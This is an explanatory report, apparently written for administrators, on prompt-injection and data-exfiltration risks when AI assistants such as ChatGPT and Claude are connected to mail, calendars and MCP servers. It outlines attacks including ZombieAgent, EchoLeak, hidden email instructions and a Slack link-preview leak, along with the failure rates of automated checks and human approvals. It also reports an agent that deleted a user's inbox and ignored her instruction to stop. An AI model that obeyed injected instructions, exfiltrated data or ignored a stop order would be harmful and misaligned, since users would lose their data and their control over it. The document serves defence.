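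All three firms work in security, so they have a reason to publicise alarming results. Their tests give an auditor little evidence of how often criminals use such methods or how often they succeed. The evidence that the attacks were possible is fairly strong for ZombieAgent, which a separate company reproduced and OpenAI fixed. It is weaker for the calendar attack, which rests mostly on Miyamura's own demonstration. An attack using EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also began with an email.

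OpenAI already knew about the danger. When Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote about the launch of ChatGPT's agent in July 2025, he warned about "untrusted content from a malicious email causing the model to leak data", as quoted in heise online's *ShadowLeak*. His warning describes the problem more precisely than advice about trusted applications does.

### Audited connectors and audited data

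Anthropic makes the same distinction in its May 2026 post: "An audited connector isn’t the same as audited data". Its example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector can pass every malware check and still load a project description containing hidden instructions into the model's context. An audit of the connector examines the program that fetches text, so it cannot cover text written after the audit.

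The post describes two risks in any outside resource: it may run harmful code, and it may bring in instructions. The usual software checks, such as reading the source and pinning the version, address the code but not the instructions. Anthropic therefore recommends scanning what a connected tool returns as rigorously as a web page, before the model reads it. A log is a poor substitute because a successful attack appears in it only as an authorised action.

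According to the post, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for general office work, send tool calls through software that can inspect the results in this way. An administrator who uses Claude's ordinary chat with Gmail should ask whether the same inspection applies there. Anthropic admits that live inspection is imperfect, but a vendor can apply it to every message, which no employee will do.

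The trusted-source warning still helps against malicious servers. An honest server can also become a threat after the user has approved it. A remote MCP server runs on its operator's computers. When an assistant connects, the server supplies a list of tools with descriptions, which the model uses to decide what to call. The operator can later rewrite a description, add a tool or change how an existing tool handles the data it receives. The operator might also sell the business or be hacked. In all these cases, the user still has the same connector with the same name.

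A program installed on the user's own computer is easier to check than a remote server, because somebody can read its code and keep using the same version. A remote server's code may change after the user approves it. OpenAI's fixed copy of a custom server's tools catches some changes, but it doesn't stop the operator from changing the code behind them, so a tool could keep the same name and inputs and start sending the data somewhere else.

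Anthropic relies on continuing review of the connectors in its directory. For all others, the post advises treating them as untrusted and running them first on fake data, somewhere a malicious tool can do little damage. This is much more useful than advice to connect only to trusted organisations. An administrator can set up a test account in an afternoon, although the test won't cover changes the operator makes later.

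Even a reputable organisation's server can be a bad choice. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a flaw in a server that Anthropic published to connect assistants to Slack. Slack fetches a preview of any web page linked in a message. If hidden instructions made the assistant post a link with private data in the address, the preview request would send that data to the attacker. This worked even if the administrator let the assistant post in only one private channel.

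The researcher reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Two days later Anthropic archived the server with no plan to repair it, while people were downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. The advisory recommends using a server from the product's own vendor, which is more likely to maintain it. Someone following the trusted-source warning might well have installed the archived server because Anthropic is well known. The warning would have been more useful if it had also advised checking who still maintains the software.

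### When a stranger's email starts the work

In the calendar and ZombieAgent attacks, the attacker had to wait until the victim asked ChatGPT for something. OpenAI's automatic tasks can remove that wait. A new Gmail message, a post in a Slack channel, or activity on a proposed code change in GitHub can start such a task.

If every new message triggered a run, the invented mailbox would start 1,000 runs a month, 160 of them from strangers' messages. An attacker among them could write at night, when nobody is watching, and could send several versions of a message to get more tries.

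How much a stranger can do this way depends heavily on the app's permission setting. If the task must ask before every action, the email can start it, but the user still sees the request before anything is sent. If the user has allowed all actions for an eligible app, the email may start a task that reads the mailbox and sends a reply without anyone approving either step.

Limiting the trigger to certain senders has the same strengths and gaps as the known-senders rule. In the invented mailbox, it would reduce the runs from 1,000 to 650, but 47 of those would still begin with a message containing an outsider's words. Limiting the trigger by subject line is weaker against anyone who knows or guesses the required subject, because the sender writes the subject line.

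Users can also share these tasks. Each recipient runs an independent copy with their own apps and permissions, so sharing does not give anyone access to a colleague's mailbox. But it could spread a careless design. If a task for sorting enquiries has no sender limit and ten colleagues copy it unchanged, strangers can start it in ten more mailboxes. If an administrator reviews the task before others copy it, each colleague doesn't have to notice the missing limit.

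ChatGPT can also feed updates from a connected app into a conversation, for example by monitoring a Slack channel at the user's request. The user may have judged the channel harmless when they set this up, but a guest who joins the channel a month later can add text to the same conversation.

OpenAI turns event-triggered tasks off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and its agreement on patient data does not cover them. Other organisations can copy that default and allow a task only after someone has written down who can trigger it, what it can read and which actions it can take without asking.

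## Checking what administrator controls can and cannot stop

Administrators can set such limits in two places. The AI vendor's console controls what ChatGPT or Claude may do, and the mail provider's console controls what outside apps may do with the company's accounts. For Outlook, the mail provider's console is Microsoft Entra, which manages a company's Microsoft accounts and sign-ins. The same questions apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini, although in each case one company runs both the assistant and the mailbox.

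A setting is most effective against data theft when it removes one of Willison's three conditions: access to private data, exposure to text written by outsiders, and a way to send data out. Several settings that sound protective do not remove any of these conditions.

### Which connectors are on, and for whom

The defaults in late 2026 depended on the vendor and the plan.

| Plan | Connectors at the start | When the assistant asks before acting |
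|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | The user connects each one | Low-risk actions run without asking |
| ChatGPT Business | Apps are on | Low-risk actions run without asking |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | A selected set is on in new workspaces; other new apps are generally off | Low-risk actions run without asking |
| Claude Pro and Max | The user connects each one | Auto mode, rolling out since late October |
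| Claude Team | Off until an owner enables them | Auto mode, rolling out since late October |
| Claude Enterprise | Off until an owner enables them | Manual mode, except in the Chrome side panel |

"On" means only that employees can sign in and connect their accounts, so a firm on ChatGPT Business may have dozens of connected mailboxes that no administrator approved. On Claude's Team plan, somebody has to approve them, but can do so for the whole organisation at once. According to Anthropic, an owner can authorise a connector through an option called auto-connect, and members get access when they first log in.

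Larger plans can limit a connector to certain people. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu administrators can assign an app to particular roles, while Business administrators have one switch for the whole workspace. Since 28 May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Enterprise administrators have been able to choose which connectors, and which tools within them, each custom role can use. These roles can narrow the organisation's policy but can't go beyond it. Role limits don't apply to owners, who may see more than an employee would, so it is better to test the settings from an ordinary member's account.

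ChatGPT administrators also can't tell from the list of installed plugins who can reach Gmail. A plugin can contain apps and skills, OpenAI's term for written instructions. Disabling an app stops the plugin from using it, but the plugin may stay installed.

Turning off the Gmail connector stops the assistant from reading employees' private mail and any text strangers have sent them. No other setting protects as much, but employees then get no help with their mail. Limiting the connector to a role gives this protection only to people outside the role. A firm might reasonably leave the connector off for payroll staff, whose mail is unusually sensitive, and on for people who mostly arrange meetings.

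Claude can also use a member's personal connectors when it works in a team's shared channels. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* states that no organisation-wide setting turns this off. An owner who wants to keep a service out of channels has to manage the connector itself. Claude does check results for sensitive information, and an owner can add topics for it to withhold.

### Which accounts may connect

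In ChatGPT, a setting called Manage domains lets an administrator list the email domains whose accounts members may connect. If the list contains only acme.com, employees can connect their work mailboxes but not their private ones. If the list is empty, they can connect accounts from any domain.

The list determines whose mailbox the assistant can read but doesn't filter incoming mail, so the training company's newsletter still gets in. For a connected work mailbox, the setting removes none of the three conditions.

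ChatGPT Enterprise has another domain restriction, which stops employees from connecting a work account to a ChatGPT workspace the company hasn't authorised, such as a personal one. Without it, an employee could avoid all the firm's other settings by using a personal ChatGPT account. To turn it on, the company has to ask OpenAI's support staff and name the apps to cover, besides verifying its domain. OpenAI warns that existing connections stay in place, so an administrator should also ask employees to disconnect work accounts from their personal ChatGPT. Anthropic offers Enterprise customers a similar restriction.

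### Which actions the assistant can take

Administrators can usually let an assistant read from a service while preventing it from changing anything there. In ChatGPT they enable read and write actions separately. In Claude an owner sets each tool, or a whole category such as write and delete tools, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and members can't override the owner's choice. Anthropic gives the example of letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it.

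Blocking the send, reply and forward tools removes the most direct way for data to leave. This is a hard limit, meaning a control that makes an action impossible rather than less likely. Blocking these tools also stops an attacker from writing to customers in the employee's name. But data can also leave through the web and other connectors, so a read-only mailbox can still meet all three conditions.

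An assistant can leak data even when it only reads. To search an outside service, it has to send a search term, which could contain something from the mailbox. If an attacker runs the service, they receive that term. *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI's help page for that setting, therefore rates both read and write actions in untrusted apps as high risk. The trusted-source warning is useful here because it tells administrators to keep such apps out.

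Vendors add tools over time, as Anthropic did when it let Claude send mail. ChatGPT lets an administrator decide in advance whether to enable all new actions, only new read actions or none. Choosing none doesn't affect actions that are already on, so the administrator still has to review those. Some apps don't offer these choices, so the administrator can only allow or refuse the whole app.

The mail provider can also restrict what an assistant does. When Anthropic added write tools to its Microsoft 365 connector on 7 July 2026, members could not use them until an Entra administrator had consented to the new permissions and an administrator had enabled the tools for the organisation. Withholding the Microsoft permission is the stronger measure, because Microsoft then won't let the assistant send mail from the account. ChatGPT has a similar arrangement, but on the Entra confirmation screen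 the administrator can only accept or cancel the whole request, which may cover several Microsoft apps. Administrators therefore need to remove unwanted permissions before opening that screen.

ChatGPT's app permissions, which determine when it asks before using an app, apply to conversations. Workspace Agents, which employees build for recurring jobs, follow controls that each agent's builder sets. A firm that has chosen its approval settings for ChatGPT therefore has to check its agents separately.

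### When the assistant must ask, and Claude's Auto mode

ChatGPT has four approval levels. "Always ask" makes ChatGPT ask before reading or changing anything. "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but makes it ask before changing anything. "Allow low-risk actions" is the default, and under it ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before higher-risk actions or refuse them. "Allow all actions" is available only for individual apps that support it, not in the standard workspace-wide selector.

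None of these levels removes any of the conditions for data theft. An approval prompt lets a person stop the assistant from sending data out, but this protection depends on the person reading the prompt. "Always ask" can also require approval before the assistant reads a mailbox, but an employee who asked about the day's mail will naturally say yes.

Claude's settings are harder to interpret because its mode can change what a permission means. The table of modes in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes what happens when Claude is about to send an email. In Manual mode, Claude asks a person. In Auto mode, an automated check reviews most actions before they run, and in Skip mode, neither happens.

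| Permission on the send tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Sends | Sends, usually without the automated check | Sends |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Sends unless the check flags it | Sends |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Cannot send | Cannot send | Cannot send |

When a tool is set to "Needs approval", a program may approve its emails in Auto mode, though the owner who chose that setting probably expected an employee to approve each one. "Always allow" is weaker still, because Auto mode checks those tools only if their connector marks them as destructive, as it might with a tool that deletes data. "Always ask" keeps a person involved in every mode, but Anthropic is still rolling it out, and an organisation's settings may hide it. Of the choices in the table, only "Blocked" prevents anyone from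 approving a tool's use by mistake.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode by default from 14 August. An update on 22 October extended this default to new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. If a Team owner enabled Gmail in September expecting employees to confirm each message, new sessions may now default to auto mode instead, even though the owner changed nothing.

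Team and Enterprise owners can make Auto mode unavailable, or keep it available but have new tasks start in Manual. By default, Auto mode is available and new tasks start in it, although Enterprise tasks mostly start in Manual. Another setting, off by default, lets members permanently allow connector tools that make changes in Cowork. While it is off, members approve these tools task by task, and Claude ignores any permanent approvals they saved earlier.

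Auto mode still prompts for approval where an organisation requires it, but Anthropic doesn't say whether leaving permanent approval off counts as such a requirement. An owner can check in a few minutes by starting a task in Auto mode from an ordinary member's account, asking Claude to send a message to a test address, and seeing whether a prompt appears.

The automated check screens actions for signs of data theft or prompt injection and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Claude then looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from Claude Code. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Auto mode blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted, far more than the testers did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic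 attacks and found that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Auto mode. The result is impressive for the models but shows little about the check, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the approval checks bypassed. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, and an attacker who tuned them against a current one would probably do better.

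Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests and says its figures apply only to Claude Code. Such a check could be less reliable for email. Deleting a production database looks dangerous whoever asked for it, but forwarding an invoice is routine, and whether it is theft depends on who receives it. If the user asks Claude to send an invoice and a malicious message supplies the wrong address, the action still closely matches the request.

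Anthropic advises users to stay close, or to consider switching to Manual, for work that involves money or "messages sent as you". This sensible advice conflicts with making Auto the default on a plan where the Gmail connector can send mail. An owner can resolve the conflict for everyone by turning off Auto mode or, better, by blocking the send tools if employees can manage without them.

### What administrators can exclude and record

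Some settings leave a connector on but hide part of its content, and ChatGPT offers several of these for Enterprise workspaces. In Google Drive, administrators can allow or block whole shared drives, but not single folders or files. In SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents, they can choose sites and exclude files with certain sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" that a company applies to its own material. In Microsoft Teams, they can block whole teams, but one-to-one and group chats remain accessible. In Outlook, they can exclude messages with chosen labels, but ChatGPT doesn't separately check the labels inside attachments.

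These exclusions mostly reduce the private data the assistant can reach. A label can keep a merger plan out of its context, provided that someone labelled the plan. It can't keep out the newsletter, because outsiders don't put a company's sensitivity labels on their mail. OpenAI's approved-sender limit on email search reduces how much text from outsiders reaches the assistant, though some still gets through in forwarded messages. Blocking a Teams team that has many guests could also reduce it.

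An empty list can have opposite effects in different settings. In Google Drive, an explicitly empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive. In Teams, clearing the lists removes the restrictions they imposed. In Manage domains, an empty list allows accounts from anywhere. OpenAI recommends testing one permitted and one restricted item with fresh requests after each change, which would catch an empty list that doesn't do what the administrator intended.

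Claude Enterprise customers can add their own check. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026), published on 5 August, describes a feature that sends every prompt and tool response to the customer's server, which allows or denies it before it reaches Claude. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks overview*, the feature is in beta and runs in Anthropic's infrastructure, so employees don't need to install anything. If the server's software searches for card numbers, it would let the newsletter's hidden line through, but software that looks for instructions addressed to an AI might catch it.

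Logs don't remove any of the three conditions, but administrators need logs to see what the assistant did. OpenAI offers its Compliance Platform only to eligible Enterprise and Edu customers, and its coverage varies by app. Business administrators can't automatically read private conversations, which protects members' privacy but makes an attack harder to trace. A company on the Business plan starts with apps turned on and has fewer records than an Enterprise customer can get.

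Owners of Claude Team and Enterprise plans can stream records of Cowork's tool calls, file access and approval decisions to their own security software. Anthropic says these records don't replace audit logging. Its Compliance API gives Enterprise security teams access to chats and uploaded files. Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) announced 28 integrations with other companies' products. An administrator could use these records to look for emails Claude sent to addresses the company had never written to before.

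### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode directly targets the outward channel. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers customers, and said most users did not need it. On 4 June, the company began extending it to personal accounts and self-managed Business accounts.

OpenAI calls the mode "deterministic", meaning it switches features off without relying on a model to judge whether a request looks dangerous. For example, it limits web browsing to cached copies of pages that OpenAI already holds. No request leaves OpenAI's network, so stolen text cannot reach a site's owner in a web address. This should block methods like the one Radware used in ZombieAgent.

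The mode also disables Deep Research, which works through many web sources, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out longer tasks on its own. ChatGPT may not show images in its replies and cannot download files for data analysis. Code written in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot reach the network. Users can still upload files and generate images.

These are substantial drawbacks. Someone comparing today's prices may get old pages or none at all, and an analyst has to upload each file by hand. An executive who mainly wants summaries of confidential documents would lose much less.

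In managed workspaces, where an administrator assigns Lockdown Mode through a role, the mode leaves the first two conditions largely unchanged. OpenAI doesn't automatically switch off apps there, so administrators choose which apps and actions stay available. If they leave Gmail's send action on, ChatGPT may still be able to send mail, which is the most obvious way for data to get out. But giving an employee a second role doesn't lift the Lockdown restriction, which takes precedence until an owner removes the person from the Lockdown role.

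OpenAI tells administrators to consider whether an attacker could see the result of an action when deciding whether to leave it on. This is a more useful test than whether the app is trusted. A private calendar entry without guests might pass. An email fails if the assistant can choose the recipient, and so does a note in a project tracker that suppliers can read. OpenAI rates read actions in trusted apps as medium risk because they don't change anything an attacker could see, but they can retrieve data that an attacker could then steal another way.

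Lockdown Mode does more by itself on personal and self-managed Business accounts, where it blocks live access to outside services and any app write actions that conflict with its protections. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reported that personal users could still use data their connectors had already synced, and that the mode can't run at the same time as Developer Mode.

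Hidden instructions can still reach ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode and distort an answer. The mode does not affect Codex's network access, so a firm that uses both products needs to restrict Codex separately. OpenAI warns that data might leave through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

### Three settings for a firm of 200

Suppose all 200 employees of a surveying firm have connected their mail, calendar and files to an AI assistant, and they make 1,000 requests a day. Of these, 560 are to find or summarise something, 190 are for a draft reply, 90 are for the assistant to send, file or change something itself, and 160 need company material together with the live web, such as checking a supplier's quote against current prices. These numbers are invented, but a firm could get its own by asking a few teams to keep count for a week.

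With everything turned on, the assistant can handle all 1,000 requests, but every employee also meets all three conditions. A malicious email could make the assistant search for contracts and send them out, and only an approval prompt or an automated check could stop it.

For the read-only option, a ChatGPT administrator enables only read actions and sets new actions to read-only or none. A Claude owner sets the write and delete tools to "Blocked". The firm loses only the 90 requests that change something, because the assistant can still write a draft in the chat for the employee to copy. Attackers cannot use the assistant to email customers or delete files. But data can still be stolen from all 200 people, because the assistant can read the mailbox and use the web in the same session.

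To also remove the outward channel, the firm could put its employees in a ChatGPT Enterprise Lockdown role that allows only read actions in the mail, calendar and file apps. It would also have to restrict Codex. On Claude, an owner can set up something similar by blocking the write tools and turning off web search, the built-in browser and Claude in Chrome. The owner would also leave file uploads to connectors off, which is the default, and restrict the network access of code that Claude runs. That network setting isn't enough by itself because it doesn't cover web search, web fetch or MCP connectors.

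The firm now loses the 160 web requests too, though ChatGPT may still answer some of them from cached pages. A malicious email can still push a message up the list or put a false bank account in a summary. It could also get the assistant to show a link that sends data out if the employee clicks it. But the assistant can no longer send data out by itself in the usual ways.

The firm can recover some of the lost work by separating people's access. Suppose 20 people in purchasing make 130 of the 160 web requests. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the firm could give them a role with live web access but no mail, calendar or file apps, and they could upload the quote they want to check. An attack hidden in that quote could expose the quote and the conversation but not the mailbox. If purchasing makes an even share of the other requests, the firm loses about 75 of those to regain 130 web requests.

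| Setting | Requests still handled, of 1,000 | People who meet all three conditions | What a malicious email could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 1,000 | 200 | Send data out, write in the employee's name, mislead the reader |
| Read-only | 910 | 200 | Send data out through the web, mislead the reader |
| Read-only, no outward channel | 750 | None, if the settings work as described | Mislead the reader |
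| The same, with purchasing separated | About 805 | None, if the settings work as described | Mislead the reader |

With read-only access, this firm loses 90 requests a day, and closing the outward channel loses it another 160. Of the two steps, the second addresses data theft. A firm whose mail contains little of value might reasonably stop at read-only, but surveyors hold clients' financial details and property plans, so the further loss seems worthwhile for them, particularly if purchasing can keep web access.

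A firm on ChatGPT Business would have trouble copying this arrangement. It can't assign apps by role, and its version of Lockdown Mode may block the live mailbox as well as the web. The firm can reduce the danger by enabling only read actions and turning off apps nobody needs.

### What a user without an administrator can set

Personal users have fewer settings, but they can still remove each of the three conditions. Leaving the mailbox unconnected removes the first two. On Claude, they can also switch off individual connectors for a conversation, so a question about travel plans needn't involve the mailbox.

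On ChatGPT, a user can choose "Always ask" rather than "Allow all actions", though only disconnecting the app removes its access. A user can also turn on Lockdown Mode under Settings and then Security. This works well for discussing an uploaded confidential file, but less well for questions about email, because the mode blocks live access to connected services. The user can turn the mode off for one chat, but that also restores web access in the chat that reads the mailbox.

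Claude users can disable individual tools, so someone who only wants summaries can switch off sending, replying and forwarding. This is safer than relying on a prompt. People who want Claude to send mail can choose Manual mode, or set the send tool to "Always ask" where that is available. Manual mode applies only in the browser or app where they chose it, so they need to choose it again on their phone. "Always ask" covers only the tool they select, and Claude may reach the same information with a different one. Choosing "Always allow" later, even in a single chat, cancels "Always ask".

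## Judging whether people can do the checking asked of them

Unless an administrator blocks an action, the last check on it is often an employee looking at an approval prompt. To stop an attack, the employee has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the assistant is about to do, and refuse. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from programmers, whose AI tools show approval prompts far more often than an email assistant does.

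### What the approval figures show

Claude Code originally let Claude read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. A November 2025 help page, Anthropic's *Security*, made users "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". In its May 2026 post on containment, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. This approval fatigue had appeared within weeks of the launch.

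Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the program. Inside it, Claude can change files in its own workspace but can't use the network by default, so it can do most of its work without asking. This cut permission prompts by 84%.

The 93% approval rate covers all prompts, most of which were presumably for legitimate work, such as running a test the programmer had just asked for, so it doesn't measure how often users approve attacks. Suppose a programmer answers 1,000 prompts, five of which would carry out an attack. Someone who refuses only those five approves 99.5%, and someone who never reads a prompt approves 100%, so the approval rate hardly distinguishes a perfect reviewer from a useless one. When Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97% in August, it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users also reject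 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task, according to Anthropic data reported by the website Hyrax.

Planting dangerous commands among the prompts gives a better measure. Hyrax reports that when Anthropic did this in its test of Auto mode, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the planted commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic ran the test while it was moving users from manual approval to the automated check, and paid testers have less to lose than people working on their own files. Even so, most office workers would find a dangerous command harder to recognise than these testers did, and the decline over a session fits what Anthropic saw in ordinary use.

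Email assistants may cause less fatigue because they ask less often. In the invented surveying firm, 200 employees made 90 requests a day for the assistant to send, file or change something. If each request produced one prompt, an employee would see about one every two days, few enough to read each one. The firm could easily lose this advantage by requiring approval for reading too. If each of its 1,000 daily requests needed four reads, every employee would answer another 20 prompts a day, nearly all for something they had just asked for.

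### Who approves without looking

Developers describe their own habits similarly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and about a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

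In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey doesn't show why, and heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. But the result gives little support to the idea that telling people about a risk will make them check more carefully.

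*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 repeat reviewers, using records of what they did instead of what they reported. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Meanwhile, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Some may have learned that the agents' code was usually good, which would make a higher approval rate reasonable, but an attacker would still benefit from the lighter inspection.

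### Watching instead of approving

Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this as a shift from checking every action to stepping in when something looks unusual. The Decoder reported that new users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and called the rise in interruptions among experienced users small.

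Supervising this way can work for a programmer who watches a long task and sees it go off course. Anthropic admits that it depends on the user being technical and attentive enough to notice. It becomes harder when several agents work at once. It is even less suited to email, because an assistant can send a message in a second, and it may reach the attacker's inbox before the employee reacts.

Interrupting an agent may also fail. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the agent's context, and nothing in the software enforced it.

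### Spotting an attack

The employee is unlikely to notice the newsletter's hidden line when the assistant reads it, even if a prompt appears before the search. Salerno and colleagues found that 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, although 58.9% would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Preferring read-only access makes sense for protecting files, but it does not protect against instructions hidden in mail.

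Checking the result may not help either. In the *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) experiment, 36 people oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. An employee who opens the newsletter to check it may be just as reassured, since the white text isn't visible there.

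People can also introduce an attack themselves. In Anthropic's exercise, an employee ran a malicious prompt that read like routine instructions, with a request to copy out passwords among the setup steps. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the passwords in 24. Because the employee had entered the instructions, nothing indicated to the model that they came from an outsider.

Users do not do much better at judging connectors. For *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), researchers built an imitation directory of 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen chose at least one malicious server. The researchers then told participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked them to identify those four. One person found all four, and eight found none, including both participants with no software or AI experience.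 Fourteen people said that star ratings, verified icons or a platform's assurances could make them less vigilant.

The participants were in a simulation with no money or data at stake, so they may have chosen more casually than they would at work. They could also inspect source code, which users of a remote connector normally can't do. The second task weakens the case for the trusted-source warning more, because its participants had a much more precise warning than any vendor gives.

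Oversight helps with some kinds of manipulation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on websites containing dark patterns, which are designs that trick visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing another eight, stopping it when they disagreed. With the agent, people avoided ten of the 16 patterns more often than when working alone, did equally well on four and worse on two. Their success with pre-ticked boxes rose from 33% to 80%, and they almost always checked the agent's actions when a prompt explicitly asked them to.

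That finding is evidence against the view that people never read prompts, though each participant saw only a few. Participants also looked mainly at what the agent had selected and noticed fewer manipulative designs overall. When a site hid relevant information, only a third avoided the trap, even with the agent's help. An injected email is more like this case than like the pre-ticked box, because nothing on the screen reveals the trick.

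### Understanding what a prompt describes

Some prompts don't contain enough information for anyone to judge the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites ChatGPT Actions and the default setting in Manus as examples of prompts that ask only "Allow this action?", leaving users "essentially guessing". Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and also found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

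*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a programmer might approve "python3 setup.py" as a routine installation step, but the command runs whatever the script contains.

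Anthropic argues that a non-technical worker using Cowork should not have to judge shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Where approval takes expertise that a typical user lacks, it recommends that administrators set an absolute boundary that is always on. The same argument applies to a connector's permission list, which uses terms that few employees know.

A prompt to send an email is much easier to understand. Yan tested prompts of this kind on 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, and the prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

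One group of 34 people had to approve every action. They approved 40% of the seven actions they hadn't requested, and spent about eight seconds on each decision across the day. Most approved a harmless call to the airport to confirm the flight, but they also approved 32% of the other six actions. Twelve people let the assistant read private messages, and seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

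In a second group, an automated check handled some actions and asked people about the rest. It referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved 46% of them. An administrator who relies on Claude's Auto mode to ask the user about anything suspicious should expect users to approve some unrequested actions too.

Members of a third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked to take actions they had not requested, they approved 67% of them. This group had the weakest protection, yet its members reported as much control as the others. Yan's result suggests that employees should not each set their own rules unless they are willing to choose "never".

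Nobody in this study had real money or messages at risk, and the assistant initiated the unrequested actions, not an attacker. A request to email bank statements to a stranger would look odder than a lounge pass. But an attacker can make a request look normal, which Yan did not test.

Better prompts can improve people's choices. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The researchers gave them Conleash, which let them approve something narrower than everything a tool could do, such as work in one project folder. Participants chose a lasting approval in 46% of decisions, compared with 13% under ordinary prompts, but each approval covered less, and Conleash asked again when the assistant went outside it. Fifteen of the 16 preferred Conleash.

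Participants could also write rules in ordinary language, such as "only send emails to @acme.com addresses". Conleash applied 45 of their 48 rules correctly. A rule like this would stop the assistant from emailing stolen data to an outsider, and the employee would write it once, before any attacker was involved. The sample was small and most participants used AI agents daily, so a test with ordinary office staff would be worthwhile before a vendor relied on the result.

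### When people heed warnings

Older research on security warnings has equally mixed results, which show what separates good warnings from bad ones. Android phones once listed an app's permissions when the user installed it. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied this screen in 2012 through a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In each study, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions, and 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. A connector's sign-in screen similarly lists technical permissions to someone who has already decided to use the service.

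People responded better to browser warnings. In 2008 Serge Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. When the browser interrupted them with a warning they had to answer, 79% heeded it, but only one person heeded a passive warning that let them carry on. In their 2013 paper, *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings shown to real Firefox and Chrome users. They reported that people continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's.

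The same paper reported that people continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, compared with a third of Firefox's. The browsers differed in how their warnings looked and in whether they remembered a user's earlier decision, so appearance alone may not explain the gap. Certificate warnings often appeared on harmless sites, so people who had seen many false alarms had some reason to ignore the next one.

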